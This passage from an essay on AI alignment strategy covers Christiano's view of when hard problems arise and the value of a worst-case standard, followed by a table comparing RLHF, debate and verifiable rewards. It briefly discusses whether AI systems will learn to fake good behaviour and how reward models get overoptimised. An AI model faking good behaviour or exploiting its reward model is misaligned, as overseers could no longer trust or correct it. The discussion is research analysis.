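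Christiano replies that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time. He expects nearly all the deep difficulties to arrive only with systems above human level, and thinks nobody knows how far above. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether systems will learn to fake good behaviour despite simple countermeasures. He says the existing arguments make this plausible but don't justify 90 percent confidence in it. If the difficulties come late, imperfect methods may align the systems that help people deal with those difficulties. Anyone applying a worst-case standard would discard those methods, along with WebGPT's citations, the repairs to reward models that delayed overoptimisation, and every fix that Chen's agents found.

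A strict critic can answer that all of this is useful but none of it is progress on the problem that matters. To that extent, the disagreement is about what the word "progress" means. But it is a mistake to apply the worst-case standard to each part of a plan separately, because a part can fail when used alone and still belong to a plan that works, as Shlegeris expects of reinforcement learning from preferences. The standard makes most sense as a test of a whole plan, before anyone relies on that plan to control a system they can't check. It is much less useful for deciding whether one piece of research improved on another.

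| Standard | RLHF | Debate | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of supervision | Good: a reward model extends a limited number of judgements | Worse: the judge has to read a whole exchange | Very good where a program can check the answer |
| Value to later methods | Good: training by debate also learns from costly judgements | Some: newer debate protocols build on it | Little: the harder proposals depend on judgement |
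| Progress net of capability | Disputed: Habryka and Christiano differ on how much it sped up AI | Unknown: no widely used product depends on it | Doubtful: its main success is more capable reasoning models |
| Fitness for automating alignment research | Partial: related methods reduce measurable failures, but raters miss errors in hard research | Unproven: it has no good way to combine related evidence | Good for research that a test or proof can check, and no help with the rest |
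| Worst case | Fails with unaided judges | Has an argument, but only under strong assumptions and only about judging answers | Passes only where the check fully defines success |
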